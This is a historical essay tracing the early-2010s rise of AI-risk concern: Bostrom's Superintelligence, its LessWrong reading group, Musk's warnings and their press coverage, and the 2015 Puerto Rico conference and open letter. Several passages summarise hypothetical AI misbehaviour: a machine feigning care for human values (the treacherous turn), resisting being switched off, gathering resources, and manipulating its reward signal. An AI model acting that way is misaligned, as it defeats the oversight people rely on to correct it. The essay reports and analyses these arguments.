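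In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks 60 people for extensive discussions. They include Yudkowsky, Hanson, Grace, Anna Salamon of CFAR, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Derek Parfit, and the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk are also on the list, so several of the people who brought AI risk to the attention of funders and laboratories had talked with Bostrom before the book was published. Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI is listed among those who gave especially detailed comments, and Malo Bourgon, also of MIRI, helped prepare the manuscript.

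Bostrom's bibliography includes a 2009 LessWrong post by Wei Dai on decision theory and a reader's comment under another member's post about simulating a worm's nervous system. Both citations would count as traceable but minor influence. Even decision theory, where the forum had probably contributed most, takes up only about one page of the book. MIRI's people contributed more by talking to Bostrom and reading his drafts.

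### What Oxford added

In *The AI Safety Landscape*, Peter McCluskey (2016), an investor who had donated to MIRI in 2009, explains why the book succeeded where the blogs had not. He thought it looked "sufficiently academic and neutral" for people to be comfortable citing it, and that similar arguments from Yudkowsky and MIRI didn't carry enough prestige within academia. A professor who cited a blog post by a self-taught writer risked some of his own reputation, whereas Bostrom's book had the backing of its publisher and his university. Newspapers could also review a book.

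The book's cautious prose also helped. Bostrom avoids the word "singularity" because of its "techno-utopian connotations", qualifies his claims heavily, and warns in the preface that many of his points are probably wrong. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* quotes his line that people facing an intelligence explosion "are like small children playing with a bomb", but he uses such vivid images sparingly, and readers reach them after he has carefully sorted through many possibilities.

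FHI's association with Oxford impressed outsiders, but the institute was less respected within the university. An academic from another department told Ough that Oxford's philosophers didn't have much regard for it. Niel Bowerman, FHI's former assistant director, said that the philosophy faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. The university still submitted the work of Bostrom and his colleagues as an impact case study to the 2021 REF, the British assessment of university research.

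Oxford imposed a hiring freeze on Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in late 2020. FHI's staff blamed bureaucratic hostility and joked about a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it had taken to get one small grant paid into their account. They had also been uncooperative themselves, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that this constantly did FHI serious harm. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologized for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians mailing list in 1996. The university suspended and investigated him, and that August it accepted the apology as sincere. It closed FHI on 16 April 2024 and told Bostrom that the email had played no part in the decision.

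### How people received it

The book reached number 17 on the *New York Times* science bestseller list for August 2014, according to Wikipedia's *Superintelligence* article. Reviewers mostly found it difficult but worth the effort. The science editor of the *Financial Times* complained that its language was sometimes opaque, and *The Economist* considered much of the book speculative but thought the subject deserved hard thinking.

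Who read the book mattered more than how many people did. Musk tweeted about it in August 2014, and Sam Altman praised it. Bill Gates told an interviewer in March 2015 that he would "highly recommend" it. In October 2015, Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* recommended the book to readers who wanted to learn about the subject. But Bostrom (2015) complained in *A Difficult Topic* that many senior intellectuals were still unaware of recent thinking about superintelligence, and that people kept bringing up science fiction.

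AI researchers received the book much less warmly. David Krueger, an AI researcher who was already worried about the danger, recalls that they widely criticized it and often dismissed it as philosophy, as if reasoning about the matter were pointless. He thought none of the critiques were very good. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, had begun speaking about the same risk in 2013, which already weakened the objection that only outsiders worried about it. But Krueger remembers people around him dismissing Russell as a representative of an older kind of AI, from before machine learning took over. By about 2016 the mockery had mostly given way to politeness, and researchers would tell Krueger that his work sounded interesting before returning to their own.

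The number of people working on the problem changed. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) says that fewer than five people worked full-time on alignment, the problem of giving AI safe goals, when the book came out. By 2016, McCluskey found a MIRI talk at an effective altruism conference hard to tell apart from one by a speaker with mainstream AI affiliations. He thought the book had catalyzed much of this shift, and that MIRI's decision to work on problems closer to machine learning accounted for a smaller part.

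McCluskey was well placed to judge the book's effect, but he did not measure it. Russell's warnings came before the book, and rapid progress in machine learning would have made the subject more pressing without it. Malo Bourgon (2016) cites both the book and the Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference in explaining why interest grew enough for MIRI to consider hiring faster. The book's distinctive effect was probably on people who already half-believed the argument but had lacked a safe way to say so. This fits McCluskey's account and would explain why the book did so little to convert the researchers Krueger met.

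MIRI gained less than one might expect. Donations from its usual supporters had stagnated by the end of 2016. McCluskey suspected that these supporters had given more freely when they felt part of a small group opposed by the mainstream.

### Objections and replies

A computer scientist at New York University reviewed the book and doubted its claims that human-level AI would soon lead to something almost omnipotent and that morality was especially hard to build into a machine. He suggested telling the machine to avoid anything that a chosen set of admirable dead people would have disapproved of. When LessWrong members discussed the review, one replied that if the programmers identified these people by the books about them, the machine could rewrite the books. The same member suspected that most of the difficulty was hidden in the word "disapprove". Another thought that a technologically transformed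 civilization would face moral questions the dead had never considered. The reviewer had partly anticipated this objection, writing that he would feel safer with a machine bound by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that decided for itself.

Many critics have also objected that a superintelligent machine would understand what people meant. Bostrom agrees that it might, but argues that it would still pursue the goal its programmers had given it. This seems to leave the programmers no good time to give it human values, because an early machine may be too limited to represent any and a later one may resist having its goals changed.

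The strongest criticism is that a machine may, for a long time, understand human values well while still being too weak to resist correction. Its makers could then use that understanding to set its goals. Language models have made this much more plausible than it looked in 2014, since they learned to interpret ordinary requests sensibly without being superintelligent. Bostrom's defenders can reply that a machine may understand a value without caring about it, and that it might pretend to care if it understood its own situation. If they are right, the problem remains, but it comes from the treacherous turn rather than from the difficulty of explaining human values to a machine.

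Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, told Ough that the picture of a single machine breaking out and taking over now looks outdated, because AI seems to be developing as many systems. He thought it "a little harsh" to call Bostrom's forecast a mistake and said it might still prove correct. In 2015, a LessWrong member complained that the book dismissed a stable ecosystem of competing AIs in a few pages. That was unfair, because Bostrom gives a whole chapter to worlds with many powerful agents, though much of it concerns wages, population and whether one agent would end up in control anyway.

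Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that much of the institute's research was of low quality. She also said it should not have treated AI, pandemics and climate change as separate risks, because the same institutions and incentives produce them. FHI usually answered that a small team could do little about such deep causes.

### The reading group on LessWrong

In late August 2014, MIRI announced an online reading group for the book. In *Superintelligence reading group*, Grace (2014) said she would post on LessWrong every Monday, summarizing about half a chapter and adding notes and questions, and that members would talk in the comments. She welcomed newcomers, including people who hadn't done the reading. MIRI intended to use her notes for a published guide. The Kurzweil Library's *Superintelligence reading group* (2014) advertised the group to readers outside the forum.

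Grace ran the reading group for 29 weeks, from mid-September 2014 to the end of March 2015. The comment counts in LessWrong's *Reading Group* total 1,753.

| Weeks | Main subjects | Comments | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | History, forecasts, paths and forms of superintelligence | 734 | 147 |
| 6–10 | Takeoff, strategic advantage, goals | 337 | 67 |
| 11–15 | Treacherous turn, failures, control methods | 207 | 41 |
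| 16–20 | Tool AIs, worlds with many agents, loading values | 184 | 37 |
| 21–25 | Learning and choosing values | 201 | 40 |
| 26–29 | Strategy | 90 | 23 |

The fall from 233 comments in the first week to 27 in the last is weak evidence of the forum's decline, because any group that reads a difficult book for half a year loses members. The busiest week after the first five was the twenty-third, with 98 comments, when the subject was Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. Members had much less to say about strategy, which governments and laboratories would soon need to think about.

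The opening discussion drew about 45 people, and Grace wrote nearly a fifth of the comments. Muehlhauser and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, both of whom Bostrom had thanked in the book, also took part, so newcomers could question people who had helped shape the text.

Some of the discussion was good. In the fifth week a member named PhilGoetz argued that adding scientists no longer produced proportionate results. By his count, significant advances per scientist had fallen a thousandfold or more between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science organizes itself, and concluded that extra intelligence might not yield extra progress at anything like a linear rate. His argument bears directly on the recalcitrance in Bostrom's fraction. Another member answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. A third, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick,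 said the same thing had happened there within a few years. The first prizewinning experiment had needed little more than a flake and some wires, while a publishable one now required a stack of several perfectly clean layers. The second member thought the available evidence couldn't show which explanation was right, but the argument continued and turned to how fame and citations are distributed among scientists.

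Members also discussed how to persuade outsiders. In the opening week, one suggested starting with economics to catch the attention of policymakers. Another member, gallabytes, focused on the book's opening fable, in which sparrows go looking for an owl egg, hoping to raise a helper, and ignore the one bird who suggests learning to tame owls first. In the comments on Grace's opening post, *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), gallabytes praised the fable as a clean introduction to AI risk and then described trying it on some acquaintances. Most of them missed the point even though they knew the book's title, and they tended to read the fable as a story about the futility of subjugating nature. This informal test suggests that people inside the community were poor judges of what would persuade outsiders.

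McCluskey was mildly disappointed that the book had so little effect on discussions among people who were already interested. They had read most of it before in other forms. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, one of the speakers was starting a reading group for the nearly complete draft in October 2013. The group, whose members were being recruited from workshop participants, met too late to influence the text.

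## Elon Musk's warnings and the press coverage they drew, 2014 to 2015

On the first weekend of August 2014, Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". American readers could not buy the book until 1 September, according to *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014). Musk was famous for electric cars and rockets and had never worked as an AI researcher, which affected both how journalists reported his warnings and how researchers answered them.

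### How Musk came to worry

According to Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk met Demis Hassabis at a conference in 2012, and Hassabis then visited him at SpaceX. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Musk was silent for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it. In *The New York Times* version, retold by Gizmodo, Hassabis said the Mars plan would work only if superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Hassabis was looking for investors at the time, so his warning was also part of a sales pitch.

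In June 2014 a CNBC presenter asked Musk, half-joking, whether people could escape AI by going to Mars. Musk answered, "The AI will chase us there pretty quickly," as quoted in Entrepreneur's *Artificial Intelligence Has Elon Musk Deeply Concerned*.

Peter Thiel had organized the 2012 conference, according to The News International's *Elon Musk*, so concern about AI risk reached Musk through Thiel and Hassabis, who both knew Yudkowsky. None of these accounts mentions LessWrong.

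Musk argued about AI in private for more than a year before he said much in public. At his birthday party in 2013, he told Larry Page of Google that machines might replace people unless someone built in safeguards. Page replied that this would simply be the next stage of evolution, and accused Musk of favoring his own species. When Musk learned that Google meant to buy DeepMind, he and Luke Nosek tried to raise money to stop the sale. Isaacson writes that they spent an hour of a Los Angeles party in an upstairs closet, on a Skype call with Hassabis.

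Musk also invested in Vicarious, a San Francisco company that wanted to build an artificial brain that could think like a person. Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher joined him in a $40 million round, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk*. By the summer of 2014 Musk had talked with Bostrom, who thanks him in the book. He had joined the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Cambridge center that Jaan Tallinn helped found, some months before CSER reported on his October remarks. Musk was therefore already in contact with several of the people whose argument he recommended in his tweet.

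### From CNBC to MIT

In the June interview, Musk told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind and Vicarious to "keep an eye on what's going on" rather than to make money. He brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which a military AI tries to wipe out humanity. Asked what anyone could do about the danger, he said he didn't know. Emerj, which keeps a timeline of his statements on AI, judged that the interview drew little attention.

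The August tweets did much better, with thousands of retweets and favorites. In the second tweet, Musk hoped that people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has no further role. He also recommended *Our Final Invention*, a 2013 book about AI risk by the documentary maker James Barrat.

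On 24 October 2014, an audience member at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) symposium asked Musk whether he planned to enter the field of AI. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* has a transcript of his reply. Musk guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat and said he was "increasingly inclined" to think there should be regulatory oversight, perhaps at the national and international level. He compared AI developers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. When the questioner joked that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would not be going to Mars, Musk said that HAL would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison.

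Most headlines focused on Musk's remark about the demon. His call for regulation was newer and more practical, though he didn't say what a regulator should do. He took the idea to President Obama in a private meeting in May 2015. Musk later told Isaacson that "Obama got it" but that he realized the president was not going to do anything about it.

Elon Musk had already given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for research when he signed its letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons in July 2015, as Huddleston (2015) reported in *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons*. The letter concerned a different danger from that of superhuman AI, since a weapon that chooses its own targets can kill people without being nearly as intelligent as they are.

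### Whom the journalists asked

Two days after the tweets, CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) noted that outlets such as Tech Times and Business Insider had cited CSER and FHI as two of the few research centers working on the problem. A sample of twenty online articles, ten about the August tweets and ten about the MIT remarks, partly supports this claim, which CSER had an interest in making.

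| Mentioned in the article | August (of 10) | October (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| FHI | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| CSER | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky, MIRI and LessWrong | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Science fiction or its films | 10 | 6 | 16 |

Bostrom's name appears so often mainly because Musk's tweet included it. When Musk didn't repeat the name in October, half the writers left it out. The institutes were mentioned less often than CSER's notice suggests, but still more often than anyone in the rationalist community.

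Most writers didn't consult an expert. Business Insider's *Elon Musk* reused an earlier interview with Bruno Olshausen, a Berkeley professor who advised Vicarious. He thought only a major and unforeseeable shift in the field would make it sensible to worry. TechNewsWorld's *Elon Musk Calls for Preventive AI Demon Wrangling* quoted market analysts, one of whom said reassuringly that computers always crash or catch viruses. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* quoted an investor who expected people to pollute the earth beyond repair before anyone got AI to work.

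Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* was the exception, with the best summary of the argument in the sample. Pasick quoted two FHI researchers, Daniel Dewey and Stuart Armstrong, and also Yudkowsky's line that an AI doesn't hate people, but "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". LessWrong came up only at the end, in connection with Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI tortures simulated copies of everyone who failed to help create it. Pasick reported that Yudkowsky had found the idea so dangerous that he deleted mentions of it from the site. The article also reprinted part of Yudkowsky's furious reply to the person who had posted it.

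Only one of the twenty articles about AI risk mentioned LessWrong, where people had argued about the subject for five years, and it did so as the setting for an embarrassing story. This fits Vaniver's suspicion that outsiders found the forum too odd to link to. The sample is small and mostly short items on technology and news sites, so it can't show what the writers of long features read. But a busier forum would probably not have changed the short items, because their writers worked from the tweet, the video and one another's stories. When they wanted an authority, they could cite Oxford or Cambridge without having to explain who the people there were.

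### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2016) made a much larger measurement in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They collected more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to May 2016 and extracted the over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated how relevant each paragraph was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and marked any hopes and fears it contained from a list of specific ones. One of the fears was loss of control, which the researchers illustrated with Skynet, the AI in *The Terminator*.

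Coverage of AI rose steeply from late 2009. The percentage of AI articles that raised fears of losing control of AI was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. Optimistic articles still outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one throughout the thirty years.

The figure for loss of control depends on few cases, since Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. They counted a fear as present if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. Requiring two votes removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases, so they kept the looser rule. As a further check, they trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, where it found a similar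 trend.

This evidence doesn't isolate Musk's effect. The study includes a 2015 article about his and Stephen Hawking's worries, but also a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Coverage began to rise nearly five years before the tweets. Fast and Horvitz suggest progress in neural networks and a front-page story about a 2009 meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California as possible causes. Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft, had co-chaired the panel behind that meeting. Researchers had therefore raised the loss of control in the press before many of them objected to Musk's warnings about it.

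### The quarrel with AI researchers

By the spring of 2015, Hawking and Bill Gates had joined Musk in warning about AI, and journalists had found people who disagreed with all three. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which Scott Alexander published in May 2015, quotes several of their articles. *Popular Science* reported that real AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence, now or in the future. Fusion profiled Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese company Baidu. It told readers they could "practically hear him facepalming" at Musk and Hawking. Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, called the singularity "so far out that we can write science fiction about it".

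The researchers had a professional reason to dislike the publicity. LeCun had written in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times in five decades, meaning that funders had repeatedly believed extravagant promises and then cut research budgets when the results disappointed. A warning that AI might soon take over the world can raise expectations as much as a boast does, because it makes AI sound powerful.

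Alexander thought the journalists kept choosing the same few skeptics, so he replied with his own list of ten living researchers. They included Stuart Russell, Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning (training a program by reward). He added Alan Turing and I. J. Good from the field's early years. He also cited a 2014 survey in which AI researchers, on average, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, but he acknowledged that people who took the idea seriously may have been more likely to respond.

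The list refutes the claim that no real expert was worried, but it can't show how common the worry was. It mixes people who feared superintelligence with people who merely expected it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, looked forward to intelligent machines as humanity's heirs. One commenter compared the researchers on the list to astrophysicists who believe in life on Mars, arguing that people who are optimistic about a thing are more likely to study it. Alexander replied that critics who dismissed experts as biased and everyone else as ignorant had ruled out trusting anyone.

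In the second half of the essay, Alexander argued that skeptics and believers barely disagreed, because both wanted a few bright people to do preliminary work and nobody to panic or ban research. Asked to clarify his view, LeCun said that even a very unlikely and distant danger called for precautionary measures and ethics panels, though there was plenty of time. Horvitz, also often cited in the skeptical articles, thought the stakes justified some effort even if the chance of danger was small.

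This was a shrewd way to make peace, but it understates the dispute. Alexander acknowledged that the two sides still disagreed about whether people could wait and deal with the problem when it arrived. The answer depends on how fast a machine could improve itself, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated in 2008. Someone who expects decades of visible warning and someone who expects a takeoff lasting days can both endorse "preliminary work" but mean very different amounts of it.

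This post drew 517 comments on Slate Star Codex. Alexander thanked people at MIRI and FLI for their help, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh commented that the post was very useful. The community's specialists were evidently reading and helping with a personal blog. Muehlhauser, who was leaving MIRI that spring, likewise used his own website to publish a list of answers to critics, *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser, 2015). He had written nine of the answers himself, including replies to Ng and LeCun.

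### One discussion in two places

On 29 May 2015, Alexander published another post, "No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work". A LessWrong member summarized it on the forum, with his permission, in *SSC Discussion*. The post has five steps:

1. If humanity survives, it will eventually create human-level AI.
2. AI will then go on to far exceed the human level.
3. Human existence will come to depend on whether the AI's goals match people's own.
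4. Useful research on that problem is possible now.
5. People should therefore start now.

Alexander gave each of the first three steps a probability of more than 95% and each of the last two around 50%. If each figure is conditional on the steps before it, the whole argument has a slightly better than one in five chance of being right. A supporter of MIRI would consider that high enough, given the stakes. The commenters on his blog mostly attacked the last two steps. They suggested that if Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock up their punch cards, and that safety research in 2015 could look equally silly later.

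The LessWrong thread ran to about 15 comments. One member was dismayed that so many of Alexander's readers relied on arguments that Yudkowsky had "demolished" years earlier on Overcoming Bias, such as that people could always pull the plug. Others debated whether doubters mostly thought AI was far away or mostly didn't believe it would want to hurt anyone. But few of the doubters were likely to see the thread. On a single forum, they would have met the people who knew the old replies. However, Alexander's blog had many more doubters, and an intact LessWrong might never have attracted them.

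### Whether the warnings helped

Alexander recalled that when he first took an interest in AI risk, around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. Public warnings from Musk, Hawking and Gates answered that objection better than an essay could. Raw Story (2014) considered Musk's tweets significant simply because someone of his stature had lent the idea credence. In December 2014, the NESS's *The Future Threat of AI* predicted that the celebrities would provide a media distraction "for a day or two", but the press was still covering their warnings five months later. In May 2015 a leading article from *The Economist*, republished by The Stream as *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence*, said that such old fears had "taken on new weight" now that famous technologists voiced them.

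Once people took the danger seriously because of Musk's reputation, it was fair to ask what he knew about AI, and Ng and LeCun plainly knew more. Much of the 2015 dispute was therefore about who counted as an expert, and even Alexander's reply was largely a list of credentials.

Musk was only partly to blame for the science fiction in the coverage. He brought up *The Terminator*, but a questioner brought up HAL, and Fast and Horvitz found that the newspaper's association of AI with science fiction had been strongest in the early 1990s. Musk's demon image was arguably worse, because a demon wants to do harm and Bostrom's machine need not. In Muehlhauser's list, which labels the points at issue in each exchange, "malevolence confusion" is the second most common label after disagreement about timing. People had learned that mistake from decades of films, and Musk's image can only have reinforced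 it. When he gave his money to FLI, The Christian Science Monitor's headline was *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*.

On balance the warnings probably helped. They brought the argument to people who would not otherwise have heard it. The researchers who scoffed had mostly been skeptical already, and the mockery that David Krueger remembered had largely faded by about 2016. A longer-lasting drawback was that AI risk became partly a story about Musk, as in The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018). In 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20% while raising billions for his own AI company, as Fortune (2024) reported. In November 2026 he was mocking Anthropic for its fears about AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026), while Anthropic was agreeing to pay SpaceX $1.25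 billion a month for computing power.

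## The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter of January 2015

On the first weekend of January 2015, about 80 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to talk about the future of AI. Their host, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), was less than a year old and had no paid staff. Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky attended, along with leading professors of computer science, law and economics. Within two weeks, many attendees had signed an open letter about AI research, and Musk had promised $10 million to fund some of that research.

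### An institute of volunteers

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, led the new institute. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) names Jaan Tallinn as one of five founding members. The others were Tegmark, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre and Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. The institute opened in May 2014 with a panel discussion at MIT. Tallinn and Matt Wage were its first donors.

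Krakovna announced FLI on LessWrong on 14 June 2014. She wrote that local scientists, researchers and rationalists came to its meetings, and she asked readers for ideas, donations and help. One project she listed, similar to the Puerto Rico conference held half a year later, was to bring AI researchers together to draw up safety guidelines and make AI safety a more mainstream topic.

The response was friendly. A commenter from MIRI recalled that Tegmark had visited during a book tour and asked how he could help. The commenter had asked for something much more modest than a new institute with a famous advisory board, which included Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the actor Morgan Freeman. About a third of the 35 comments were about whether "x-risk", short for existential risk, was a silly abbreviation. One reader asked whether FLI would work with intelligent people who disagreed with MIRI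 about important things, and nobody answered.

János Kramár was another link to the rationalist community. He spent part of the summer of 2010 as a visiting fellow at MIRI's forerunner and organized two workshops in Boston under MIRI's name in 2014, before he joined the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as a researcher and event organizer. These details come from his entry in FLI's list of conference participants, *The Future of AI* (2015).

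### Three days in San Juan

Tallinn funded the conference, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) told the public about it only afterward. The organizers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that they wanted candid and constructive discussions, though Robohub (2015), a robotics news site, noted that some would call the meeting "secretive". The press had illustrated Musk's remarks with science fiction the previous autumn, so professors had good reason to want privacy when speculating about superintelligence.

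None of the eleven members of the scientific organizing committee worked for MIRI or FHI. They included DeepMind's three founders, Russell, his textbook co-author Peter Norvig of Google, and Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on AI. Two other members, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, had chaired the AI researchers' own panel on long-term questions in 2008 and 2009. An academic who received the invitation would have seen it as coming from the leaders of the field. But FHI did help plan the conference, and it lists itself as an organizer and as a co-author of the technical agenda (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015).

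The guests were more mixed than the committee. The caption to FLI's group photograph names 79 people, including Aguirre, who took the picture and was edited in later. At least ten of them worked for Google or DeepMind, six for FHI and four for MIRI. The program began with subjects that the guests could discuss without having to defend a belief in superintelligence. On Saturday morning they heard overviews of law, economics, the prospects for human-level AI and, from Russell, the long-term future. They spent that afternoon on jobs and wages. On Sunday morning they discussed when human-level AI might arrive, and were told to save questions about machines' goals until four o'clock.

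The four o'clock session was called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind, the roboticist Murray Shanahan and the novelist Vernor Vinge. By then the guests had spent a day and a half together, including two long breaks for discussion on the beach.

Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher who became its director later that year, described the atmosphere as "electric". He wrote for MIRI that he had arrived expecting to answer objections to the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious risk, but instead found a "rapidly-formed consensus" that many challenges lay ahead and that people should work on them together. Soares published this account the day before a fundraiser, so he had reason to be enthusiastic. The consensus he described is also quite weak, since someone who thought superintelligence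 was centuries away could agree that many challenges lay ahead.

Some of the agreement predated FLI. The panel that Horvitz and Selman chaired had been skeptical of an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research on how to understand and check the behavior of complex systems. Horvitz had recently provided the first funding for a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford. MIRI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) noted that two of the 18 research areas suggested in the study's founding paper amounted to the problem of controlling a superintelligence.

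Russell probably did the most to turn this scattered interest into a common position. He advised FLI, helped organize the conference, gave its opening talk on long-term AI, helped draft the research agenda and headed the list of signatories. Yudkowsky could not have done these things with the same effect, because he had neither students nor a textbook. But Russell's influence had limits. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who led the deep learning research then transforming AI, aren't in the photograph, and though they signed the letter, they continued to play down the danger.

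LessWrong learned of the conference after it was over. In a post titled *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a member linked to the slides and predicted "another extraordinary year for AI risk concerns going mainstream". The post drew only a few comments. One reader doubted that the writer Sam Harris had been there, though he had. Another hoped to hear about the highlights, but no participant replied.

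### A letter without the word "risk"

The open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, has four paragraphs. The first two describe AI's progress in tasks such as speech recognition and translation, and suggest that AI might one day help end disease and poverty. In the third, the signatories recommend more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and say that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". In the last, they call this research important and timely.

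The open letter doesn't contain the words "risk", "danger", "safety", "superintelligence" or "extinction". The nearest equivalent is "potential pitfalls". The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down or call for the regulation that Musk had favored in October. Some of them had been much blunter elsewhere. In April 2014, Hawking, Russell and Tegmark had co-written an article warning that AI's long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* quotes that article and calls the letter "rather modest".

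CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by 11 January. More than 8,000 people eventually signed. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) lists about fifteen outlets that covered the letter, including the BBC and the *Financial Times*.

*AI Magazine*, published by the field's main scientific society, reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The reprint supposedly lists the earliest signatories in the order they signed, but the names look too neatly grouped for that. AI researchers come first, then entrepreneurs, then scholars from other fields, and then the staff of MIRI and FHI. Bostrom's name comes after 44 others, and Yudkowsky's after 47.

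LeCun is eleventh on the list of signatories. He dismissed the singularity in the press that same spring, so his signature can't mean that he accepted the argument about AI risk. Thousands of other signatories may not have accepted it either. By signing, they endorsed research on making AI do what people want, which hardly anyone opposes.

### The document attached to it

The letter's third paragraph refers readers to a longer document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), drafted by Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of FHI. Its first half covers near-term issues such as unemployment, self-driving cars, privacy and autonomous weapons. The second half covers most of the technical problems that MIRI and Bostrom had been writing about. The document introduces four kinds of failure with examples any engineer would accept, then discusses what each would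 look like in a much more capable machine.

| Problem | Near-term example | Long-term version |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system meet its specification? | Proving mathematically that a program has no serious faults | A machine that rewrites itself can't easily prove its successor trustworthy, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem |
| Validity: was it the right specification? | A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible keeps dumping the dirt and collecting it again | A capable system manipulates the signal that rewards it |
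| Security: can someone manipulate the system? | Defending it against hackers | Building a container for an AI that might itself do harm |
| Control: can people correct it once it is running? | Passing control of a car between computer and driver | A system with a task to finish has reason to prevent people from switching it off, and to gather resources |

The right-hand column is close to the argument in *Superintelligence*, but a reader could agree with it without accepting any forecast. The drafters claimed only that the chance of AI surpassing people at most mental tasks in the foreseeable future was "non-negligible". They compared the research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. They also noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933. The version of the agenda that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published in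 *AI Magazine* added that Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours after Rutherford's remark.

The document discusses the intelligence explosion last. It reports the earlier panel's skepticism, then quotes a paper that Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, wrote for the Stanford study, about superintelligences that "would threaten humanity". This is the starkest phrase in the document, and it comes from Horvitz even though dozens like it were available in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing.

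The bibliography gives a rough measure of how far the community's papers had reached.

| Works by | All references (95) | Cited in the long-term half (39) |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI authors | 8 | 8 |
| Bostrom | 2 | 2 |
| Posts or comments on LessWrong | 0 | 0 |

MIRI and Bostrom supplied about a quarter of the works cited on long-term problems and none of those on near-term ones. MIRI is the only organization that the drafters named as an example of existing work on superintelligence. Yudkowsky's name doesn't appear anywhere. He co-wrote two of the eight MIRI papers, but the bibliography shortened their author lists to the first author and "et al."

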